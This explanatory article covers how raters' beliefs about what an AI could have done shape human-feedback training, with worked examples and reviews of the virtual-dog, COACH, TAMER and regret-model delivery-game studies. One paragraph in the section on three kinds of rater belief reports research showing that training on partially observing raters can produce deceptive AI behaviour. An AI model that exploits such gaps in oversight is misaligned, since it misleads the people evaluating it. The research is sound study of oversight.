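# How evaluators' beliefs about what an AI could have done shape their feedback

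## What raters compare an AI's behaviour with

Learning from human feedback means training AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. Engineers use it for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. A person watches a simulated robot or reads a chatbot's answer, then scores it or picks the better of two. A learning algorithm adjusts the system to produce highly rated behaviour more often. Researchers call the person giving feedback a labeler, an annotator or an evaluator. Here, "rater" means any of these, or a language model that stands in for a person.

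A rater judges an AI's behaviour by comparing it with something, such as what the system normally does or the best anyone could have done. Often the rater only imagines this comparison point. A rater who imagines it wrongly, perhaps by assuming that a broken tool works, gives a wrong label, and training passes the error on to the system.

### From a judgment to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described an influential version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents (the systems that act) to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving the learning algorithm the true score. While an agent practised, a program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and sent them to contractors, who marked the better clip, a tie, or "can't tell". At the same time, a neural network learned a reward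 function from their answers. This function estimates the reward for each step, a number for how good the step is, and the agent practised to collect as much estimated reward as it could. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

A preference model connects the clips to the rewards. It is a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another. In the version that Christiano and colleagues used, R1 and R2 are the sums of the rewards inside each clip, known as partial returns:

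P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

The probability that a rater prefers one option depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, about 73% when that option's sum is one unit higher, and about 95% when it is three units higher. Fitting the reward function means searching for rewards that make the raters' actual choices likely.

The same method trains chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), illustrates it with a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Many such comparisons train a reward model, which scores any answer. A second stage trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too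 far from its earlier behaviour. Newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training now combines human comparisons with tasks that have automatically checkable answers and large amounts of feedback from AI models. Academic researchers have found that AI-written preferences perform about as well as human ones, but Lambert writes that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

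Some methods use scores instead of comparisons, and their designers disagree about what a score means. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, sort these methods into two groups. In one group, a score is treated as a reward, an immediate rating of the current step. In the other, it is treated as a judgment of the step that also considers everything likely to follow from it.

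### Value and advantage

Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat. The *state* is the agent's situation, here the temperature of the room. The *actions* are turning the heater on and turning it off. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". For a chatbot, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

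The *value* of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Write s for the state, a for the action and π for the policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s and following π

The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same expectation with one change: the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows π only afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

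A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same situation. In a room at 65°F, turning the heater off has a negative advantage under the policy above because the room takes longer to reach the temperatures that earn reward.

All of these quantities depend on the policy π, so the same action gets a different advantage when V is computed for a different policy. Most disputes about what raters compare an AI's behaviour with are about which policy to use in V.

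One possible baseline is the agent's current policy, meaning how it usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that an action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's current behaviour, is a good model of the scores people give. They built an algorithm that uses those scores to update the policy directly, without a reward model. On this account, praise fades as the agent learns, because once it always takes the good action, that action is no better than usual and its advantage is zero. Raters can't see the policy itself, so they have to estimate it by watching the agent.

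Raters may instead compare an AI's behaviour with the best possible policy. An optimal action then has an advantage of zero, and no action can have a higher one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, based a preference model on regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of that policy. They assume that people can recognise an optimal decision, and concede that this will hold less well where raters lack expertise.

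A rater may instead compare the behaviour with what they think this particular agent can do, which could be well short of the ideal. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) put the rater's imagined policy into the formula and call the resulting values the rater's capability belief.

Finally, a rater may compare an answer only with the other answer on the screen. Lambert points out that the winner in a preference dataset is often better "relative to the alternatives shown" but not correct. Christiano and colleagues tried to hold their contractors to this sort of comparison by telling them to judge only events they could "actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

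### One delivery, several verdicts

Suppose a robot delivers a parcel from a depot in 12 minutes. It usually takes 15. The fastest route on the map takes 8 minutes but crosses a closed bridge, and no other route takes less than 12 minutes. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit and the choice of route is treated as a single action, Q for this trip is −12.

| What the rater compares the trip with | V | Advantage of the trip |
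|---|---|---|
| The robot's usual 15 minutes | −15 | +3 |
| The best route, for a rater who thinks the bridge is open | −8 | −4 |
| The best route, for a rater who knows the bridge is closed | −12 | 0 |
| The 14 minutes that a rater thinks this robot can manage | −14 | +2 |

So the trip is 3 minutes faster than usual. A rater who thinks the bridge is open judges it 4 minutes slower than the best route, while one who knows the bridge is closed finds no fault with it. A rater who compares it with another recorded trip needs none of these figures, and rates it above a 13-minute trip but below an 8-minute one from the week before the bridge closed.

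The rater who gives −4 saw the whole trip and timed it correctly. The mistake concerns a bridge that the robot never went near.

The mistake may do no harm if the rater makes it about every trip alike. The same rater would give −7 to a 15-minute trip, so the gap between the two trips is still 3 minutes in favour of the faster one. MacGlashan and colleagues rely on a result that makes this exact for their algorithm. A trainer can subtract any amount from the scores, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state, and the policy still moves in the right direction on average over many trials. V also cancels out when a rater compares two trips that start from the same depot on the same morning, because it appears on both sides.

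It no longer cancels out when the two clips start from different situations. Suppose the bridge is closed on Monday and the robot takes 12 minutes, the best it can do. On Tuesday the bridge is open, and the robot takes 10 minutes when it could have taken 8. Measured against the best available route, Monday's trip scores 0 and Tuesday's scores −2, so the formula above gives Monday an 88% chance of being preferred. A rater who thinks the bridge was open on both days scores the trips −4 and −2, and the formula gives Tuesday the 88% chance instead. This situation arises in practice, since the segments in Christiano and colleagues' experiments generally began from different states.

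A rater's mistaken belief does more harm when the clips are unfinished. Suppose two clips end just after a fork in the road, one with the robot heading for the bridge and the other with it on the longer road. A rater who thinks the bridge is open expects the bridge route to take 8 minutes in total and the longer road 12, and so prefers the first clip. If the robot will in fact have to turn back and need 20 minutes, the rater has preferred the slower route. The mistake changes Q for only one of the two actions, so subtraction can't remove it.

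A label also doesn't record what the rater compared the behaviour with, so whoever designs the algorithm has to assume a comparison. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analysed the case where raters compare each segment with the best decisions available, but the algorithm is built on the assumption that they compare the segments' total reward. The algorithm then learns an estimate of the advantage relative to the best policy and uses it as a reward.

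Treating the estimated advantage as a reward does not harm the final behaviour if the estimate is perfect, because the same policies remain optimal. An imperfect estimate can cause harm. Comparisons between clips of equal length determine only differences, so adding a constant to every step fits the labels equally well. If the constant leaves some loop with a positive total, an agent that adds up its rewards does best by circling forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. The researchers ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treated the estimate as a reward with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 trials, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

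Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because it usually treats each answer as a complete task with nothing after it, so the highest-scoring answer is the same under either reading.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

A rater can be wrong about *what the agent did*. Suppose the robot leaves the parcel at the wrong door, out of view of its camera, and the rater believes it was delivered correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models raters who see only part of what happened and estimate the rest, and proves that training on their choices can produce deceptive behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a remedy, still theoretical, in which the learning algorithm explicitly models what the rater believes happened.

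A second camera would correct the mistake about the parcel, but it wouldn't help the rater who is wrong about the bridge, because that belief concerns *what the agent could have done*. Even a complete recording of the trip may not show alternatives that never happened. To get them right, a rater needs to know which roads are open, which tools work, and what the agent has permission to do.

Raters can also compare the behaviour with *what the agent will be able to do after training*. This comparison matters because a label affects only future behaviour. Suppose that on another delivery the robot gets down a flight of steps and arrives in 10 minutes, when the ramp would have taken 12. The rater has seen that the descent was possible, but whether to reward it depends on how often the trained robot will fall. If a fall adds 30 minutes, the steps are faster on average only if the robot falls on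 fewer than one trip in 15. A rater who expects one fall in 50 will prefer the steps. If the trained robot actually falls on one trip in five, training on that preference will lead it to take a route that averages 16 minutes.

Dandekar and colleagues define the rater's belief as an estimate of this future policy. They are less sure how people form the estimate. Raters may base it on the agent's behaviour as they currently perceive it, on past experience with similar agents, or on a guess at the highest performance such agents can reach. Early in a robot's training, these estimates could differ widely, so two raters who agree about the steps, the ramp and how bad a fall would be could still give opposite labels.

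## The virtual-dog study: feedback measured against what the agent usually does

Until 2017, methods for learning from human scores generally assumed that people give an action the same score regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having online participants train a virtual dog.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant had to teach the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided the green tiles but took longer than necessary, going left, then up, then to the goal.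 A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

The dog made the trip three times. After every step, the participant moved a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock, through "Do Nothing", to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so nothing the participants did affected it. On the first two trips, its behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third trip, every dog took the alright route.

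The key comparison was between the groups' scores for the first step of that third trip. Every dog made the same move from the same tile, so any difference had to come from what participants had seen or heard before.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
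| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column gives Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's scores lean to one side of zero. People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The evidence for praise is fairly weak, since a Z of 1.71 would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The evidence that the groups differed is stronger, with p < 0.01 in a test across all three. In pairwise comparisons, the "bad" group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple tests), but "alright" and "good" did not differ significantly.

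MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. Working backwards from the means, standard deviations and test results suggests very roughly 15 to 25 in each group.

### Why the good dogs didn't score lowest

A rater who compared the dog only with its own past should praise the third trip after two bad ones, give about zero after two alright ones, and punish it after two good ones. The "good" group should therefore have given the lowest scores, but the "alright" group did (−18.3, compared with −10.8 for the "good" group). That gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people go easier on a good dog that slips. It is more surprising that people punished the alright dog at all, since it was only behaving as it had before.

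One possible reason is that participants also had the ideal route in mind. They had seen it and knew that speed mattered, and anyone scoring against it would mark the detour down in every group. Ho's related thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, shows that people can score a dog without knowing its history. Ho, a co-author of the dog study, had 39 people rate single steps by 24 different dogs. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the permitted path, even one leading away from the goal.

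Participants may instead have been punishing the alright dog for failing to learn, since they had already scored it through two whole trips without seeing any change. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of what people were told from the effect of what they saw, because every dog behaved as described. A dog that was described as bad but behaved well would have shown how much the description alone affected feedback.

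### Three habits of trainers

Textbooks on behaviour modification teach trainers to praise good behaviour less as it becomes routine, to react more strongly to bigger changes, and to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it once the learner usually does better. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that a trainer would do all three if their scores equalled the advantage. The advantage is the action's value minus the value of the agent's current policy.

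Suppose a dog at a fork can cross the garden, take a detour or take the best path, with values of 0, 6 and 10. Assume the dog behaves perfectly after the fork, so these values stay fixed even if its habits at the fork change. The value of its current policy is then the average of these values, weighted by how often it makes each choice.

| How often the dog chooses garden / detour / best path | Value of its policy | Advantage of garden | Advantage of detour | Advantage of best path |
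|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 1.6 | −1.6 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 8.6 | −8.6 | −2.6 | +1.4 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

Praise for the best path falls from 8.4 to 0 as the dog starts taking it regularly. In the top row, the best path gets nearly twice as much praise as the detour because it is a bigger improvement on the dog's usual choice. Feedback on the detour drops from +4.4 to −4, even though the detour is no worse than before, because the dog now usually does something better.

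Human trainers follow this pattern only partly. In another of Ho's experiments, 41 people trained a dog that improved and then walked perfectly for seven straight days. By then its advantage was zero, so praise should have stopped. Average praise did fall, but only 17 people showed a statistically clear reduction, and only three of those stopped altogether. People who had trained real dogs cut back much more than people who hadn't.

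The slow decline probably wasn't due to people misjudging the dog. In a similar experiment with 37 people, ratings of the dog's ability correlated 0.93 on average with how reliably it was programmed to choose the right step. But the dog moved on a small grid in full view, and raters may find a more complicated agent harder to judge.

Declining praise is also weak evidence by itself because, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, trainers may get tired. But fatigue can't easily explain the dog study's main result, since all three groups had already scored two trips and still disagreed about whether the next step deserved praise.

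### What goes wrong if the score is treated as fixed

The best-known method built on the older assumption is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe the trainer's scores as a function of the state and the action. A program learns to predict these scores, adjusting its prediction toward each new score the trainer gives, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer has supposedly already taken the consequences into account.

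Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Programs that learned without a trainer were clearing five lines or fewer by then, although some reached hundreds of thousands after many more games. But Knox and Stone suspected that their assumption was false, because they thought trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. They therefore recommended learning algorithms that could follow a "moving target".

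Following the target isn't enough if the agent treats each score as an absolute level. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward.

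Suppose, for example, that the program predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is praise, but it is less than predicted, so the program lowers its prediction for staying. Once that prediction drops below 3, driving forward has the higher predicted score. A trainer who praises less as the robot improves can therefore undo what the robot has learned.

### COACH: using the score as an advantage

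MacGlashan and colleagues built an alternative called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a program that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has a human critic. Write θ for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s,a) for the probability of taking action a in state s, f for the trainer's score, and α for a small step size. The update is:

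change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

1. The agent picks an action according to its current probabilities, and the trainer scores it.
2. The program computes ∇π(s,a), the direction in which to change θ so that this action becomes more likely.
3. It divides by the action's current probability. Without this step, common actions would gain more influence just because the agent takes them more often.
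4. It multiplies by the score and the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and a zero changes nothing.

The dog in the top row of the table crosses the garden 80% of the time. When it tries the detour, it gets a score of +4.4. With a softmax to turn θ into probabilities and the step size of 0.05 from the researchers' simulations, this score raises the chance of a detour from 10% to about 14% and lowers the chance of crossing the garden from 80% to about 75%. If the dog later prefers the best path, the same detour gets a negative score and becomes less likely.

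Over many such updates, scores equal to the advantage move the policy towards higher expected reward until it reaches a local optimum, a point where no small change helps. If the trainer misjudges the dog's usual performance, the error does no harm on average, because it shifts all the scores in a state equally. COACH also uses each score only once, when it arrives, whereas TAMER combines scores from different stages of training, when the trainer may have had different standards.

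The researchers compared the methods on an 8 × 5 grid, using formulas instead of human trainers to generate the feedback. When the feedback equaled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER did not improve at all in 29% of its runs, even after 100 attempts at the task. When each correct action earned a fixed reward, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Which method is better therefore depends on how people score the agent's actions.

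Training a real robot adds a timing problem, because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late and the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The real-time version of COACH therefore applies each score to an action from six steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one score can affect several of them. The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three of the five. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the experiment tests the algorithm more than it tests how ordinary people give feedback.

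The original COACH used simple policies and hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended it to neural networks that take only raw pixels as input. This version, Deep COACH, learned two tasks in the video game Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room. Learning each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 scores. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, but they were two of the researchers and knew the theory, and feedback to a neural-network version of TAMER also declined.

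Deep COACH gets more out of each score by storing it with the actions that led up to it and reusing it in later updates. This brings back some of TAMER's difficulty, because the program corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the stored actions but doesn't change the score itself. If a trainer praised a detour when the agent was a beginner, that praise can still count in the detour's favour after the agent has found something better.

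### E-COACH: allowing for other kinds of feedback

COACH's guarantee depends on trainers giving advantage-like scores, and the dog study suggests they do so only approximately. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for a step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. They concluded that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores γ, the discount on later rewards.

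The example has five states in a row, with the agent starting in the middle. Going left brings rewards of 4 and then 10, and going right brings 10 immediately. With a discount factor of γ, the left side is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 9, so the agent should go right. COACH, trained on immediate rewards, treats γ as 1 and goes left for a total of 14.

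The case against COACH is weaker for the other kinds of feedback. Shah and colleagues say COACH fails for the same reason when trainers mark actions 1 or 0, but they give no separate example. In a task that never ends, an agent that always matches the target gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever the discount factor. The paper is also inconsistent about advantage feedback. The abstract lists it among the cases where COACH can do badly, but in a later section Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH should converge.

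Their fix, E-COACH ("episodic COACH"), counts the steps since the start of each episode and multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. It also keeps a record of the episode's earlier actions that doesn't fade, so a late reward can still strengthen an early decision. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though with immediate rewards and advantages the policy it converges to may not be the best overall. In long tasks, the discounting leaves late feedback with little effect. At γ = 0.9, a score at step 50 has about half a percent of the weight of one at the start.

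Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH on a 10 × 10 grid, where it learned well from each kind of feedback, but the scores again came from formulas. None of the three formulas reproduces the results of the dog study. Immediate rewards and 1-or-0 marks would have been the same in every group, and a pure advantage score would have been about zero for the alright dog.

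## The delivery-game study: preferences measured against the best available decision

In the dog study, people punished dogs that were only behaving as usual, perhaps because they were comparing the dogs' route with the ideal one. Knox and colleagues built a preference model on that comparison. They tested it by showing people pairs of short clips from a delivery game and asking which clip was better.

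### Where adding up rewards goes wrong

The usual preference model assumes that raters tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in that segment. Most work on learning from comparisons took this for granted. *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* (Knox, 2023) called the assumption "unstudied and unvalidated".

Two cases cast doubt on the partial-return model. In the first, a van loses one point for every step it takes before reaching its goal. In one segment, the van takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them.

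In the second, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the segment ends just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. Another car starts out about to hit the wall but escapes with a scrape, which incurs a penalty. The model predicts that raters will prefer the first car, even though it is about to crash.

### The regret model

Knox and colleagues proposed that raters instead compare each decision with the best one available at that moment. Write V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a) for the values of a state and an action under the best possible policy. The regret of a segment is what its decisions threw away:

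regret = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

Each term is the action's advantage with its sign reversed, so an optimal decision adds zero and any other decision adds a positive amount. A logistic function turns the difference between two regrets into a probability:

P(rater prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, which leaves a simpler formula:

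regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

So, unlike partial return, the regret model accounts for how good the agent's situation was at the start and how good it is at the end. Suppose both vans start five steps from the goal, a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 100.

| | Van heading for the goal | Van heading away | Car that escapes | Car about to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* at the start | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
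| Partial return | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| V\* at the end | −3 | −7 | 0 | −100 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, by partial return | 50% | 50% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, by regret | 98% | 2% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The escaping car has no regret because a scrape was the best it could manage from where it started.

When outcomes depend on luck, the full formula evaluates a decision by its expected outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how an experimenter trains them and what the screen shows.

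### The game and its raters

The game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses one point for each move on ordinary road and two for each move on brick. A roadblock takes away an extra point, and a coin adds one. Coins never run out, but collecting one only makes up for the point lost by moving, so the best plan from every square is to reach the destination.

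Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk and paid each $5. They presented the points as dollars and told people to make as much money as possible. People drove the van around practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then played twice on the real map. After that, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

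Participants then took a quiz. The researchers discarded the data from 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, and from another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Both models predict that people will avoid sheep, so the second filter probably didn't favour either model.

### How well each model predicted the answers

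The researchers measured each model's fit by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
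| Regret with adjustable weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well, partly because no model can do better than a coin flip on an answer of "same". The size of the gap between the two models depends partly on which pairs people saw, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagreed.

The last row of the table shows how much each part of regret mattered. For this version, the researchers fitted separate weights for the start value, partial return and end value to people's answers. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the weights were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. The regret model requires 1 for the end value and −1 for the start value.

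People therefore cared almost as much about where a segment left the van as about the points it earned on the way. They gave only half the expected weight to what the van could have achieved from its starting square, which is the value that compares the segment with the best available decision. So the study is stronger evidence that raters look ahead than that they measure behaviour against the ideal. The weights are averages, so they could come from a mixture of people who made the full comparison and people who didn't make it at all.

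### From answers to driving

Learning a reward function is harder with the regret model than with partial return. V\* and Q\* depend on the rewards the algorithm is trying to find, so in principle it has to solve the whole game again for every set of rewards it considers. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 driving policies and recorded what each would run into from every square, such as bricks, coins and sheep. For any candidate rewards, the program adds up what each policy would earn and uses the best total as an estimate of V\*. The researchers left out every policy that was optimal under the game's true rewards, so that the program didn't have the answer in advance.

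They then computed the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it by the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is perfect. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. To see how many preferences each method needed, they divided the 1,812 preferences into equal groups and learned from each group separately.

With groups of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With groups of about 90, 36 or 18, the regret model did so more often. Its average score was also significantly higher for the groups of 90 and 36, though not for the groups of 18 (p = 0.076).

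Results with simulated raters were similar. On 100 random maps, the researchers generated preferences from each model, then used the same model to learn from them. With three preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving on 51 maps and the partial return model on 41. With 3,000 preferences, the regret model did so on 96 maps and the partial return model on 91.

### What unlimited labels could reveal

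Knox and colleagues also asked what an algorithm could learn from unlimited labels covering every possible pair of segments. They call a preference model *identifiable* if such labels always contain enough information to find the best policies. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Regret can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only in segments where every decision is optimal, so those segments rank highest and together show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the labels must therefore have the same best policies.

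Partial return fails this test in three situations. The first is when a task's length depends on what the agent does. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between segments of equal length, but it can change which behavior is best. If each step's reward is −1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the agent then maximizes its total reward by never reaching its destination.

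In the delivery game, this problem made the partial-return model fail on the first 1,437 preferences collected, which came from pairs that gave no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. Learning from them with partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while learning with regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected a second batch solely to help the partial-return model. It included segments that ended early, and the program counted any time after the end as worth zero. When they removed those segments, the score went back to −12.7. The near-optimal results for partial return therefore depend on this added data, and on the assumption that raters see the time after a delivery as worth nothing.

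The second situation involves risk. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases, so no one can tell from the labels whether to gamble. It would help if the rater were sometimes inconsistent, because how often someone prefers one outcome to another is evidence of how much the two differ.

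Finally, a one-step segment, such as a single chatbot answer, has no later rewards in it. Under partial return, labels for such segments can't be used to infer how heavily the rater discounts future rewards, though this discounting often affects which policy is best.

The proof for regret concerns raters whose preferences follow the true V\* and Q\*. A rater who wrongly believes that an optimal move is a mistake will rank the wrong segments highest, and collecting more labels won't correct that.

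### When regret-based labels pass for rewards

Training on partial return often works well, even though partial return describes people's choices poorly. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward. If raters judge by regret, the algorithm treats the advantage as a reward. A perfect estimate of the advantage leads to the same best policies as the true reward, because the highest total an agent can reach is zero, and it reaches zero only by always choosing a best action.

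Using the advantage can speed up learning because the advantage at each step already includes the long-term consequences. On 100 simulated grids, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward, although the estimates came from 100,000 error-free preferences per grid.

When the estimates are imperfect, the estimated advantage of the best action in a state may be above or below zero, which can leave an agent circling forever or stopping too soon. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with every later step fixed at zero, reduced the problem on 30 test grids but didn't remove it. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the reward stage and having the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage.

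Their argument also makes sense of the practice in chatbot training of treating each reply as a complete task, even though a conversation can have many turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one turn, but if it is an advantage, it already takes into account the best that could follow, and the same code is correct without changes. More recently, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) built a chatbot training method directly on regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) counts partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models.

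However, an advantage depends on the options that existed, or that the rater thought existed, when the rater gave the label. In the parcel example, losing one point per minute is a sensible reward whether or not the bridge is open, but a learned advantage for driving toward the bridge becomes wrong when the bridge closes.

### When raters can't recognise the best decision

The delivery game partly tested the regret model's assumption that raters can recognise an optimal decision. Hatgis-Kessell explains in *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, a thesis from the same project, that the game's designers deliberately made optimal behaviour hard to recognise. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best move from most squares was not. Regret still predicted raters' answers better than partial return did.

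But these raters had trouble working out the best route, which is different from being wrong about the rules. They could see the whole map, had practised on it, and had passed a quiz. Two of the quiz questions asked whether it is ever a good idea to hit a roadblock or drive over brick, and the correct answer to both was yes. Someone who answered no would presumably judge a sensible shortcut to be a mistake. The analysis leaves out the labels of the 58 people who failed the quiz, which would have been the most useful for studying false beliefs about the van's options. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) later used the same game to try to change how raters compare segments.

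Wrongly assuming the regret model may also be riskier than wrongly assuming the partial return model. Knox and colleagues simulated raters who followed one model while the algorithm assumed the other. The algorithm did worse when it assumed regret and the raters used partial return than in the reverse case. This didn't worry Knox and colleagues, since people don't appear to use partial return, but the simulation didn't include a rater who uses regret and misjudges which options were available.

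*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) examines that case. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure to its right as quickly as possible. A rater wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a segment in which the robot goes left. The algorithm uses the correct map, where the left side is a dead end, and interprets the preference as if the rater were using the same map. Under that assumption, the preference can only mean that the rater wants the robot to be on the left, so the algorithm learns a large reward for going there.

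Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a segment by its partial return plus the value the rater places on its final state, whether or not that value is correct. The algorithm can learn the rewards and these values separately because two segments that end in the same state have the same final value, so any preference between them must come from a difference in their rewards. In the treasure example, the rater's mistake affects the learned value of the left edge but not the learned reward function.

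They tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated raters who had the same goal, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same rewards from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy, about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues had from people. The guarantee also requires each rater to have one consistent picture of how the future will unfold, which real raters may not have.

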